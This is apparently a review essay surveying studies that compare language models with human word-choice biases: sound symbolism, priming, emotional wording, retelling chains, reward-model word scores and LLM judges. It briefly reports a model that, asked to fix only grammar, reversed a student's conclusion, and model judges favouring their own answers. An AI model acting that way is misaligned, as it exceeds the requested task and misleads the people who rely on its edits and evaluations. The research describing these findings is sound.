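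Their simpler test, a choice between "rounded" and "pointed", shows how easily a model can appear to share the human bias. MiniCPM-o-4.5 called *bouba* rounded 90% of the time, as most people would, but it also called *kiki* rounded 84% of the time. Qwen3-Omni answered "rounded" in 89% of trials when that option came first and in 45% when it came second.

Most of these tests measure how models interpret words, not how they choose or invent them. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 invent words for 68 ordinary meanings in the language of a fictional South American tribe, which they described as relying heavily on sound symbolism. Its word for "movement" was *looana*. The researchers then showed 672 Czech and German speakers two real words and two invented ones and asked them to match each invented word to a real one, so guessing would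 be right half the time.

People matched the invented words to the right meanings 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the group and the word list. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, at 75% to 82%. In an earlier study, Czech speakers matched real Turkish, Japanese and Hindi words to the same kind of meanings only 57% to 61% of the time.

Sound symbolism in the strict sense probably explains only part of these results. People and models did better when a long real word had a long invented counterpart, and in several of the model comparisons, length was the strongest cue measured. Resemblance to the Czech or German word also helped. An earlier prompt had produced slightly altered Czech words, such as *zvířeto* for *zvíře* ("animal"), and the final prompt may not have fully prevented this. GPT-4 was also told to use sound symbolism, so the experiment shows that it can do so in a way people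 understand, but not that sound affects its word choice without such an instruction.

Readers rely more on consonants than on vowels to identify a word. *ChatGPT Relies More Heavily on Consonants Than on Vowels to Recognize Words* (Toro, 2026) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on answers collected in mid-2024. The model had to choose which of two misspellings was more similar to a word, such as *nateral* or *nalural* for *natural*. It chose the one with the consonants intact 76% of the time in English and 72% in Spanish.

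This is unsurprising for some of the English items, because *fathor* and *rivur* sound almost exactly like *father* and *river*, while *fatheg* and *rives* do not. Anyone judging by pronunciation would make the same choice. But Spanish vowels keep their distinct sounds much better, and the effect in Spanish was nearly as large. The comparison with people is indirect, because Toro did not ask people the similarity question and the human experiments mostly measured how fast people recognised words after briefly seeing some of their letters.

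### Names that are easy to say

No one appears to have published a test of whether models favour words or names because they are easy to pronounce. The experiment by Newman and colleagues with names and trivia claims would be simple to repeat with a model.

The nearest evidence comes from Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*. They asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, to choose between pairs of common American first names, using 50 wordings of the question and showing every pair in both orders. When only one name began with a vowel, four of the models chose it about three quarters of the time. Names with a larger share of vowels, or of soft, *bouba*-like sounds, also tended to be chosen.

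The preference for soft sounds is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The softer name won 53% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. Blumer and colleagues also decided every pair using random rankings of the names, and in one of three such rankings the softer name won 58% of the time. The preference for initial vowels is much stronger, but it could partly reflect fashion, because the models also favoured names that were popular for babies in 2020. Many of those names, such as Olivia and Emma, begin with vowels. However, models showed similar preferences for the sounds of invented city names, which have never been in fashion.

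Models also tended to choose shorter city names, but length did not affect their choice of first names. The researchers' list of features for first names does not include ease of pronunciation, though shorter names and names with many vowels may well be easier to say. The researchers also did not ask people to choose between the same names, so it is unknown whether people would have chosen differently.

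Studies that swap the names on job applications cannot show whether pronounceability sways models. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models identical profiles under names that suggested different races and genders. In the four hiring comparisons where they found a consistent difference between groups, names associated with white men scored lowest, by a small margin. Names that suggest different races also differ in familiarity and in the social class they suggest, and the researchers say that no study of this kind can fully separate the three. A test of pronounceability would need names from the same region that differ only in how hard they are to say, like the ones Newman and colleagues used.

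### Short words for predictable meanings

People choose *math* over *mathematics* more often when the context makes the meaning predictable. For example, they choose *math* more often after "Susan was very bad at algebra, so she hated…" than after "Susan introduced herself to me as someone who loved…". The usual explanation is that this is efficient, because a short form is enough when a listener can nearly guess the word, while a longer form makes an unexpected word easier to catch.

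Surprisal quantifies this. Suppose the meaning carries 1 bit of surprisal in the algebra sentence and 6 bits in the neutral one. A speaker who uses *math* (4 letters) in the first and *mathematics* (11 letters) in the second conveys 0.25 and 0.55 bits per letter. Swapping the forms changes these rates to 0.09 and 1.5, because the speaker now uses eleven letters for something the listener expected and only four for something new.

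The linguist George Zipf showed in 1935 that common words tend to be shorter. *Looking forward* (2025) describes a 2011 proposal by Piantadosi and colleagues that a word's length should depend on how predictable it is in context, not simply on its frequency. This explanation of word length is disputed. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) found that frequency predicts length better, and that more accurate estimates of predictability made the newer proposal fit worse. The evidence about speakers is stronger. Several experiments have found that speakers prefer short forms, and according to *Back to the Future*, they also spend less time pronouncing nouns, verbs and other content words that the preceding words make predictable.

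Cai and colleagues had the models choose between the short and long forms in 40 such sentences. Vicuna chose the short form equally often whether or not the context made the meaning predictable. ChatGPT chose it 26% of the time when the meaning was predictable and 20% when it was not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.101).

The paper counts this as a failure for both models, but the evidence is much clearer for Vicuna. In a direct comparison with the original human data, context affected Vicuna less than it affected people, while the size of the effect for ChatGPT did not differ reliably from that for people (p = 0.336). ChatGPT clearly differed from people in choosing short forms far less often in both contexts.

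A model that predicts text well should reproduce this bias, because the human habit should be visible in its training text. The model has no obvious reason of its own to prefer short words, since it doesn't type or pronounce anything, and a long word that is a single token takes no more computation than a short one. Cai and colleagues suggest that tokens may hide the pattern. GPT-4, for example, splits *cockroach* into *cock* and *roach*, but *roach* on its own into *ro* and *ach*, so the model may not treat them as two forms of one word. Another possibility is that ChatGPT used short forms so rarely that context could make little difference. Perhaps post-training taught it to write *mathematics* because the full form looks more correct, though the experiment cannot show that.

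### Words the model has just read

*Post* can mean mail or a job. People who have recently read "The man accepted the post in the accountancy firm" are more likely to answer *post* with a word like *work*, an effect psychologists call **priming**. Cai and colleagues gave the models a batch of sentences, then asked for associations to ambiguous words. ChatGPT's answers fitted the less common meaning 53% of the time after a sentence that used the word that way, and 33% without one. When the sentence used a synonym (*job* in place of *post*), the figure was 38%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the word itself having appeared with that meaning.

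Models seem to show this effect more strongly than people. In *HLB*, Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave ten of the experiments to 20 newer models and compared them with 1,905 English speakers who did the same tasks. Models resembled people least on the priming task. After reading *post* used to mean a job, 20% of people gave an answer related to that meaning, compared with 18% after reading the synonym, a gap of 2 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 52% and 38%, a gap of 14 points.

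This is probably because a person has to remember the earlier sentence, while a model still has it word for word in the prompt. The model was also about twice as likely as people to give the job meaning after the synonym, so it seems to respond strongly to the topic of the earlier text as well as to the word itself.

HLB scores each model by comparing its answers with people's. If P is the distribution of people's answers to an item, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, the score is

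1 − ½ [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)],

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical. But high scores can hide large differences. If 20% of people and 52% of a model's runs gave one of two possible answers, the score would still be about 0.92, using logarithms to base 2.

Newer models were not consistently more humanlike. Llama-3.1-70B was more humanlike than its predecessor, GPT-4o did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5, and the third version of Mistral-7B was less humanlike than the first. The benchmark includes the test with *math* and *mathematics*, but its discussion of individual experiments covers only priming.

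The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model shows priming at all. People recognise *nurse* faster after *doctor*, and Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-3. A model doesn't take longer to respond to harder words, so they asked GPT-3 whether a string of letters could form a word and measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They put wide gaps between the letters to make the task harder.

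When the prompt introduced the first word with a phrase such as "'doctor' is a word", a related first word raised GPT-3's confidence from 0.56 to 0.76 for four-letter targets. When the prompt gave the first word by itself on the line above, a related word lowered confidence slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74. This second version was the closest to the human procedure, in which people usually just see one word after another.

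Recent reading affects sentence structure too. After completing a sentence of the form "gave the overall to his mechanic", ChatGPT was more likely to write "showed his hand to the nurse" than "showed the nurse his hand", and the effect was stronger when both sentences used the same verb. None of these experiments includes the most direct test of priming in word choice, which is whether a model that has just read *commence* then uses it where it would otherwise have written *begin*.

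### Had the models read the experiments?

*Bouba*, *kiki*, *maluma* and *takete* are so well known that a model may have learned the published answers, a problem called contamination. The results of Cai and colleagues show signs of it. When they asked ChatGPT whether the invented words were English, it classified *maluma* as English in 8 of 20 trials.

To check, they removed the items that the original papers had used as examples and analysed the rest. With six of the 20 words removed, ChatGPT still called round-sounding words round 80% of the time, compared with 58% for spiky-sounding words. The gap shrank from 30 percentage points to 22, so the removed words may have contributed to the effect, but they did not produce all of it. The result for gendered names also held, though they had removed only one of its 16 items.

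The same check for priming is hard to trust. The researchers report removing 14 of 39 ambiguous words, yet the percentages afterwards are identical to those for the full set, as are most of the other statistics. This looks like a copying error. If so, the effect may well remain without those words, but the published figures don't show it.

Even when famous items are removed, a model trained on text about sound symbolism may have learned the general rule that *k* and *t* sound spiky while *m* and *b* sound round, and it can apply that rule to words nobody has ever published. The new words built by Jeong and colleagues therefore prevent a model from repeating memorised answers, but not from applying a memorised rule. A model could also learn the rule from ordinary vocabulary, without training on any psychology, and its answers would look the same.

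Tsai and colleagues provide the clearest sign that testing models on famous words can mislead. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched recordings of *bouba* and *kiki* to the right shapes every time, in all ten languages they analysed. People in the original study chose the expected shape 81% of the time for *bouba* and 62% for *kiki*. On the 536 less familiar words, the model's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.39 and barely reflected the acoustic features that best predict human ratings. The researchers think the model probably recognised the two famous words. A test of only those two would have suggested that it shared the human bias and showed it more consistently than people do.

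Contamination can make a model look more human than it is, but it cannot easily explain why a model fails to show a published effect. The preference for *math* in predictable sentences was published in 2013, and if the training data for ChatGPT or Vicuna included that finding, it was not enough to make the models reliably reproduce it.

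## Do models favour emotional words, and which kind?

*Disaster* and *setback* can describe the same event, but they feel different. A model can favour one for that reason only if it has learned, in some form, how people feel about the two words. The simplest check is to have the model rate words on the scales psychologists use with people, which measure how pleasant a word feels (its valence) or how strongly it stirs the reader (its arousal).

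### Ratings of single words

Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, ran this check on 21 rating scales, using 695 words that children learn early. They told four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) to answer as native English speakers, then averaged ten ratings per word. The models ranked words by concreteness much as people do, with correlations above 0.82. No model's correlation with people reached 0.45 on arousal. The models' valence ratings matched people's better, and the researchers list valence among the features for which models might reasonably replace human raters.

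Models also agree with one another about valence more than about arousal. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected 74.9 million ratings from ten openly available models, covering more than 100,000 words and 14 scales. They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

Suppose the average arousal rating across all words and models is 5. Models generally rate *party* as exciting, which adds 2. One model rates all words slightly high, which adds 0.5. If that model also rates *party* 1 point higher than these two effects predict, its typical rating for the word is 5 + 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 8.5. Kriegmair and Wulff call this last point idiosyncrasy because it is specific to one model and one word. Variation between runs of the same model is noise.

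Idiosyncrasies of individual models accounted for 4.8% of the variation in valence ratings, the lowest share for any scale, and 22.6% of the variation in arousal ratings, the second highest. But the ten models could agree with each other and still differ from people. Averaged over the 14 scales, their correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.67.

Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that models match people poorly on arousal partly because they have no bodies. Another possible explanation is that some models misread the scale. In the study that supplied the human ratings, 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm, the reverse of what most people would expect, and both teams kept their instructions close to the originals. A model that read the scale backwards would match people badly and would also look idiosyncratic. GPT-4o's arousal ratings had a correlation of −0.25 with the age at which children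 learn the words, compared with 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and close to zero for people, so one of the models may have reversed the scale. But when Hagihara and Miyazawa gave the models up to half of the human ratings as examples, which should have corrected a misread scale, they saw no clear improvement overall.

The format of the question can also matter a great deal. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). When each sum had its own prompt, eight of nine assistants rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway from zero to the bottom. People doing the same task rate gains and equal losses as about equally intense. The asymmetry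 also appeared in a base model, so post-training is unlikely to be its only cause.

Marks and Vollberg then had two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the sums in a single prompt. The advantage for gains disappeared in GPT-5-nano and turned into a slight advantage for losses in Kimi. The ratings also became far more sensitive to the amount of money. The researchers described them with the curve

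strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

where β sets the overall level and ρ sets how quickly the feeling grows. With one sum per prompt, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20, so ten times as much money made the feeling at most 10^0.20 ≈ 1.6 times as strong. With all the sums together, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, and ten times as much money made the feeling roughly seven to ten times as strong.

These ratings are of sums of money, but they are a reason for caution about word ratings too. Hagihara and Miyazawa listed all 695 words in one prompt, whereas Kriegmair and Wulff gave each word its own prompt. If models rate words as they rated the sums, a model's rating of *disaster* could depend heavily on whether *setback* is in the same list.

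### Answers to emotional cues

A model that rates words as people do may not favour the pleasant ones when it writes. Word association is closer to word choice than rating is, because the model has to produce a word. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) took 20 very positive and 20 very negative cues from the Slovene branch of the Small World of Words, including the Slovene for *freedom* and *death*. They asked three models for three associations with each cue. The table shows the average valence of the answers, from 0 (extremely negative) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (extremely positive).

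| Source of answers | Positive cues | Negative cues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| GaMS-9B, a Slovene model | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The three models followed the tone of the cue and often exaggerated it. All three gave more unpleasant answers than people did to the negative cues, and two gave more pleasant answers than people did to the positive ones. A model with a general preference for pleasant words would have given more pleasant answers than people to both kinds of cue.

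Vintar and Javoršek offer a simple explanation. People often answer a word with its opposite, which usually has the opposite tone, and the models almost never did. People also gave answers that had little to do with the cue's tone. In response to *death*, one person wrote "why are bananas yellow". Answers like these bring the human average closer to neutral. Most models give only a few typical answers in association tasks, so their averages don't shift in this way. The exaggeration may therefore come from the models' lack of variety and have little to do with emotion. The researchers consider 40 cues too few to generalise from.

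### Emotional words in essays and conversations

In longer texts, models do seem to favour pleasant words. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, which the students had revised after receiving expert comments. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the comments, and asked for revisions. They then counted emotional words using a standard list of thousands of English words labelled as positive, negative or linked to emotions such as fear and trust.

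When the models revised the essays, they raised the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. When students revised their own essays, the density of each kind typically changed by less than 5%. If the two lower figures come from the same revisions, and the two higher figures do too, the ratio of positive to negative words rose by only about a tenth (1.37 / 1.24 ≈ 1.10, and 1.54 / 1.38 ≈ 1.12).

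Some of the increase may have little to do with emotion. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and determiners, such as *the* and *this*, by 25% to 50%, while using many more adjectives. Words like *the* carry no emotion, so removing them raises the proportion of every kind of emotional word even if the model adds none. The word list also ignores context. GPT-5-mini wrote that self-driving cars "promise to reduce crash rates", which is a hopeful claim, but *crash* would probably count as negative.

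Word counts can miss a change of meaning. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". Both versions contain one word for good things and one for bad things, but the revision reverses the comparison.

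In conversation, by contrast, one study found that models used fewer emotional words overall than people did. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models play groups of people in a chatroom, each with a social role, and compared the messages with two collections of chats between paid volunteers. The models' messages were more positive on average, while people used more informal language and more words of disagreement and negation.

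The essay and chat comparisons gave different results on whether models use more emotional language than people, perhaps because the human texts were so different. A student writing an argument for a newspaper may hold back emotion that the same student would show in a chat. In both comparisons, the balance of pleasant to unpleasant words was more positive in the models' text, though only slightly in the essays.

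The chat result varied with the type of model. Two of the eight, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Both were less positive than the other six, and o3 did not differ significantly from people in one of the two collections (p = 0.971). Bian and colleagues think that reasoning may interrupt a tendency to produce agreeable text. That is plausible, but reasoning models also go through different post-training, which could have the same effect. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to vary only how much a single model reasons.

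Agreeable messages may also lead to more agreeable messages. In chats between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became steadily more positive as the number of copies rose above five. Each copy's input includes what the others have written, so a slightly positive tone in one message can carry over into the next.

VADER, the program that scored the messages, adds up the scores of the emotional words in a text and converts the total, x, into a number between −1 and 1 with the formula x / √(x² + 15). A message with one mildly happy word worth 2 points scores 2 / √19 ≈ 0.46. A message with three such words scores 6 / √51 ≈ 0.84, even if it is three times as long. If the models wrote longer messages than people, the extra length would account for part of the gap.

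### Choosing between emotional options

If models simply preferred pleasant things, they should also prefer them when choosing between emotional options. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers told the models to pick at random among options designed to be equally good, and repeated every question 50 times. A dozen of the questions, most of them with pictures, involved emotions.

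Zheng and colleagues found no positivity bias that the models shared. Most of the models had clear preferences, but some consistently chose positive emotions and others leaned toward negative or neutral ones. Grok 4 Fast showed weaker preferences than the rest.

Another question offered a choice between "90% success rate" and "10% failure rate", which mean the same thing. Nearly every model overwhelmingly chose the success phrasing, except Qwen 3.6 Plus when the question was in English. A preference for pleasant wording may therefore be more consistent across models than a preference for pleasant emotions, though one question is weak evidence. The test also compares the models' choices with an even spread rather than with the choices of people, who don't usually choose at random.

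### What survives when people retell a story

In the tasks so far, models rated, answered, revised or chose. Shortening a story to retell it also requires deciding what to leave out. Psychologists study this with a **transmission chain**, a laboratory version of the telephone game. The first participant reads a story and retells it, the second reads only that retelling and retells it, and so on. The researchers then check what is left of the original.

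A chain of retellings makes small preferences easier to see. Suppose each retelling keeps 90% of the bad events in a story and 80% of the good ones. The difference is 10 percentage points after one retelling and 22 points after three, when 73% of the bad events (0.9³) but only 51% of the good ones (0.8³) remain.

*How cognitive selection affects language change* (Li, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2023) tested which words survive when people retell stories. According to Young (2024), in *Words subject to survival of the fittest*, participants retold 97 short stories over three generations of retelling, producing about 2,700, 6,500 and 7,400 versions in turn. Words were more likely to survive if they were learned early in life, concrete, or arousing, like *fight* and *sex*.

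Concreteness mattered far more than the age at which people learn a word. A one-standard-deviation increase in concreteness, roughly the step from an average word to one more concrete than five in six words, made a word 45% more likely to survive. The same three properties also predicted which words became more common in English texts between 1800 and 2000, but valence had a different effect in those texts than in the retellings.

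Ease of memory probably explains part of the human pattern, because a participant who has half forgotten a story has to rebuild it from whatever words come to mind. A model still has the whole story in its prompt. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (2024) compared the two directly, and its results fit this explanation. Words learned early in life survived better in people's retellings, even after the researchers controlled for frequency, length, concreteness and valence. The age at which people learn a word made no difference in ChatGPT's retellings.

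### What survives when ChatGPT summarises one

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tracked which events and facts, rather than which individual words, survived repeated summarising. They gave the version of ChatGPT available on 9 January 2023 the materials from five earlier experiments with people. The prompt asked ChatGPT for a shorter summary and allowed it to leave information out. ChatGPT then summarised its own summary using the same prompt, for three steps in all. They ran five such chains per experiment.

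ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people did in all five. The last column of the table gives the estimated difference, in percentage points, in the share of content that survived.

| Content that survived better | Content that survived less well | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
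| Social information, such as an affair | Other information, such as the weather | 32 |
| Threats, such as a shoe that can sprain ankles | Other negative statements and neutral ones | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented myths | Other details | 8 |

The story in the second experiment follows a young woman on a flight to Australia. It includes a negative event (she sits near a man with "a nasty cold"), a positive one (she moves to business class), and ambiguous ones, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. When ChatGPT's summaries specified which, they mostly described him as stealing it, as people's retellings do.

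ChatGPT's similarity to people is easiest to explain for threats. The prompt in that experiment presented a report meant to help a friend decide whether to buy running shoes. A sensible summary would keep the warning about sprained ankles and drop the remark that the fabric may smell. ChatGPT may have kept threats because they were the most useful facts in the report, in which case the experiment measured good editing as much as bias. The same doubt applies to the stories, because a negative event often drives the plot. A test would need stories in which the good and bad events matter equally to the plot.

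ChatGPT's results also differed from those of people in some ways. In the original experiment on stereotypes, people at first kept more of the details that contradicted a stereotype, and a preference for stereotypical details emerged only further down the chain. ChatGPT preferred stereotypical details from the first step. People kept gossip and other social information equally well, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute such differences to the different origins of the biases. People's biases may arise from attention, memory or the wish to communicate, but the researchers argue that a model's biases can come only from training.

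Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the text hardly changed after that. The result therefore applies more to ordinary summarising than to long chains, which makes it more relevant to everyday use. However, the model is almost four years old, and each experiment used only five chains. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected most of these biases to persist in later models, since developers have little reason to treat a preference for social or threatening information as harmful, but the original chains cannot confirm that for the models of late 2026.

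### Longer chains

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, the newest being GPT-4o-mini from July 2024. They started from 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts. At each step, the model rephrased the text, wrote a new one inspired by it, or continued it. The researchers used software to score each text for rudeness (which they call toxicity), positivity, reading difficulty and length, but did not track individual events.

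Rudeness fell to almost nothing very quickly. The change in positivity depended on the task. When models rephrased texts, both cheerful and gloomy ones mostly kept their tone. More open tasks changed the tone more, generally making it more positive.

To estimate where a chain was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score:

final score = I + s × starting score

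If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process would bring every text closer to the same score, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. The strength of its pull is 1 − |s|. If I is 0.4 and s is 0.5, the attractor is 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 would finish the first chain at 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.1 and the second at 0.45, and further chains would bring it ever closer to 0.8.

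The attractor for positivity was significantly higher for the two open tasks than for rephrasing. It also varied by model and was lower for Llama 3 8B than for most others. Chains of either Llama 3 model tended to split into a positive group and a negative group, so an average score describes them poorly. The researchers compared the base and assistant versions of two models and found no large difference in positivity.

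Long chains can show effects that don't appear after a single step. In one of the open tasks, Mistral's texts were less rude than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less rude. This is compatible with the finding that ChatGPT's summaries changed little after the first step, because a short summary has little left to remove, while a model that writes something new at each step can keep moving away from the original.

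### Bad news in pleasant words

ChatGPT kept more bad events than good ones, yet models that revise essays, chat or write new texts tend to move toward a more positive tone. Both findings can be true because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which pieces of content survived, while Abdulhai and colleagues, Bian and colleagues, and Perez and colleagues scored the wording.

A retelling could turn "a man with a nasty cold" into "a fellow passenger who was slightly under the weather". The bad event still counts as negative content that survived, but the wording is milder. A text can become more positive in this way even if it loses more good events than bad ones.

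For example, suppose a story has ten good events and ten bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 9, raters give the description of each good event a valence of 7 and each bad one a 3, so the average is 5. A summary keeps four good events and six bad ones. With the original wording, its average would be (4 × 7 + 6 × 3) / 10 = 4.6, gloomier than the story. If the summary describes every event one point more pleasantly, its average is 5.6, more cheerful than the story. The summary would then show a negativity bias in its choice of events and a positivity bias in its tone.

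People also seem to have both tendencies. Dodds and his colleagues found that human vocabulary leans toward the pleasant in ten languages, yet people in transmission chains retain negative events. It would not be surprising if a model learned both tendencies from human text.

But none of the studies described here shows one model doing both in the same text. They used different models, tasks and kinds of writing. The version of ChatGPT that kept negative events dates from January 2023, while the models that revised the essays are from 2025, so newer models may treat bad news differently. The revisions also changed the essays' content. One student listed several arguments against self-driving cars, including the loss of profit in other industries, before siding with the technology. GPT-5-mini made the tone more positive and dropped much of the negative content, replacing the list with the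 remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation.

The task may explain the difference. To shorten a story, a model needs to keep the events the plot depends on, and many of those are bad. A model asked to improve an argument may cut the points against it. If so, the same model could keep negative content in one task and remove it in another, and neither result would show a general preference.

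An experiment could measure content and wording together. Researchers would write new stories, which no model could have read in training, with equal numbers of good and bad events. One group of people would rate how much each event matters to the plot, and the researchers would match the good and bad events on those ratings. Other people and several current models would then receive the same instructions, with some asked to shorten the story, some to retell it freely and some to improve it.

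Coders who did not know which texts came from models would mark the events that survived. Raters would then compare the description of each surviving event with the original. This gives two numbers for every text:

- content gap = share of bad events kept − share of good events kept
- wording shift = average valence of the surviving events' new descriptions − average valence of the same events' original descriptions

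If the content gap and the wording shift are both above zero, the text keeps more of the bad news but describes events more pleasantly. If the content gap is below zero and the wording shift is above zero, the text is more positive in both content and wording. Researchers would also need to compare the size of both numbers with the same numbers for people.

The raters should score arousal too. Replacing *disaster* with *setback* makes a sentence calmer as well as less unpleasant, and people favour arousing words when they retell stories. A model could therefore keep every bad event in a story and still make the story much less memorable.

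## Do models prefer familiar, easily predicted text when they judge it?

People tend to like and believe what they find easy to read. To test whether model judges do the same, most researchers use surprisal to measure how easy a text is for a model. They average the surprisal of the text's tokens and often convert the average into **perplexity**, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their surprisals are 1 and 3 bits, the average is 2 and the perplexity is 2² = 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

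Familiar phrasing tends to be easy for people to process and predictable for a model, in both cases partly because of past exposure. But psychologists usually attribute people's preference for it to a pleasant feeling of low effort. A model isn't known to have such a feeling, and it uses as much computation on predictable tokens as on surprising ones.

Surprisal also misses some of what makes a sentence feel acceptable. Many people see nothing wrong with "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to work out what it means. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three illusions that fool people, using perplexity and surprisal to measure acceptability. None of the models showed the illusions consistently. A judge that favours predictable, low-surprisal text therefore may not share the human preference for fluent text.

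### How reward models score single words

A reward model will score any answer, unlike an assistant that answers *beach* with *sand* every time. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available reward models by having them score every one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 score about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 score about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. The researchers then repeated the test with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest".

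Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater would choose the first answer:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

One small Gemma model scored *LOVE* at 4.56 and *miracle* at 3.86, which corresponds to *LOVE* beating *miracle* about 67% of the time. The models often differed on which answers were best, and a small Llama model ranked *freedom* first.

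Most of the ten models nevertheless tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. The table shows how many did so to a statistically significant degree, before and after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is.

| Prompt asks for | Higher scores for common words | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
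| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect and write that it remained after controlling for sentiment. For "best", however, the control nearly eliminated it. Common words tend to be pleasant, and pleasant words are good answers to that question, so a reward model whose scores did not depend on frequency would still give many common words high scores. The result for "worst" is harder to explain by sentiment, because a pleasant word should score badly on that question.

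Even that result is weaker evidence than Zajonc's, because nobody varied how often these models had seen a word. A common word may score higher because it is a more sensible answer. Some rare words also score highly. The Gemma model that scored *LOVE* highly also gave one of its highest scores to *sonder*, which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

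Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference for common words comes from the base models that developers turn into reward models. Ratings can also affect how individual words score. The small Llama model gave *homosexuals* one of the lowest scores in its vocabulary, and the researchers think that words for minority groups score badly because they often appear in answers that raters rejected as unsafe.

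The scores also depended on how the question was framed. When asked for the best or greatest thing, most models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When the models were asked for the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, although only five of the ten showed this. The researchers compare this to an experiment in which people chose between an exciting holiday with big advantages and drawbacks and a safer, duller one. People tended to choose the exciting holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which to cancel.

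This comparison is somewhat weak. Choosing one of two holidays has the same outcome as cancelling the other, which is why the human result is odd. But "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" are different questions, and a sensible judge would pay more attention to differences among bad things when answering the second. The finding may still matter for training, because developers usually ask raters which answer is better and rarely which is worse. Christian and colleagues think this could make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers.

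### Judges and predictable answers

Several groups of researchers have found that language models favour predictable text when they judge whole answers. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, call this familiarity bias, while *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it likelihood bias. It might explain why models often seem to favour their own answers, since a model can usually predict its own text easily.

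Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, which just gave a list, but GPT-4 preferred its own, which first explained that it couldn't see physical objects.

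The gap between those two percentages isn't all favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so a judge that had only learned what good answers usually look like would also tend to pick GPT-4's answer when the judge was wrong.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often judges and people chose the first answer. Most of the six judges they could test this way favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. The researchers conclude that judges favour familiar text, whether or not they wrote it.

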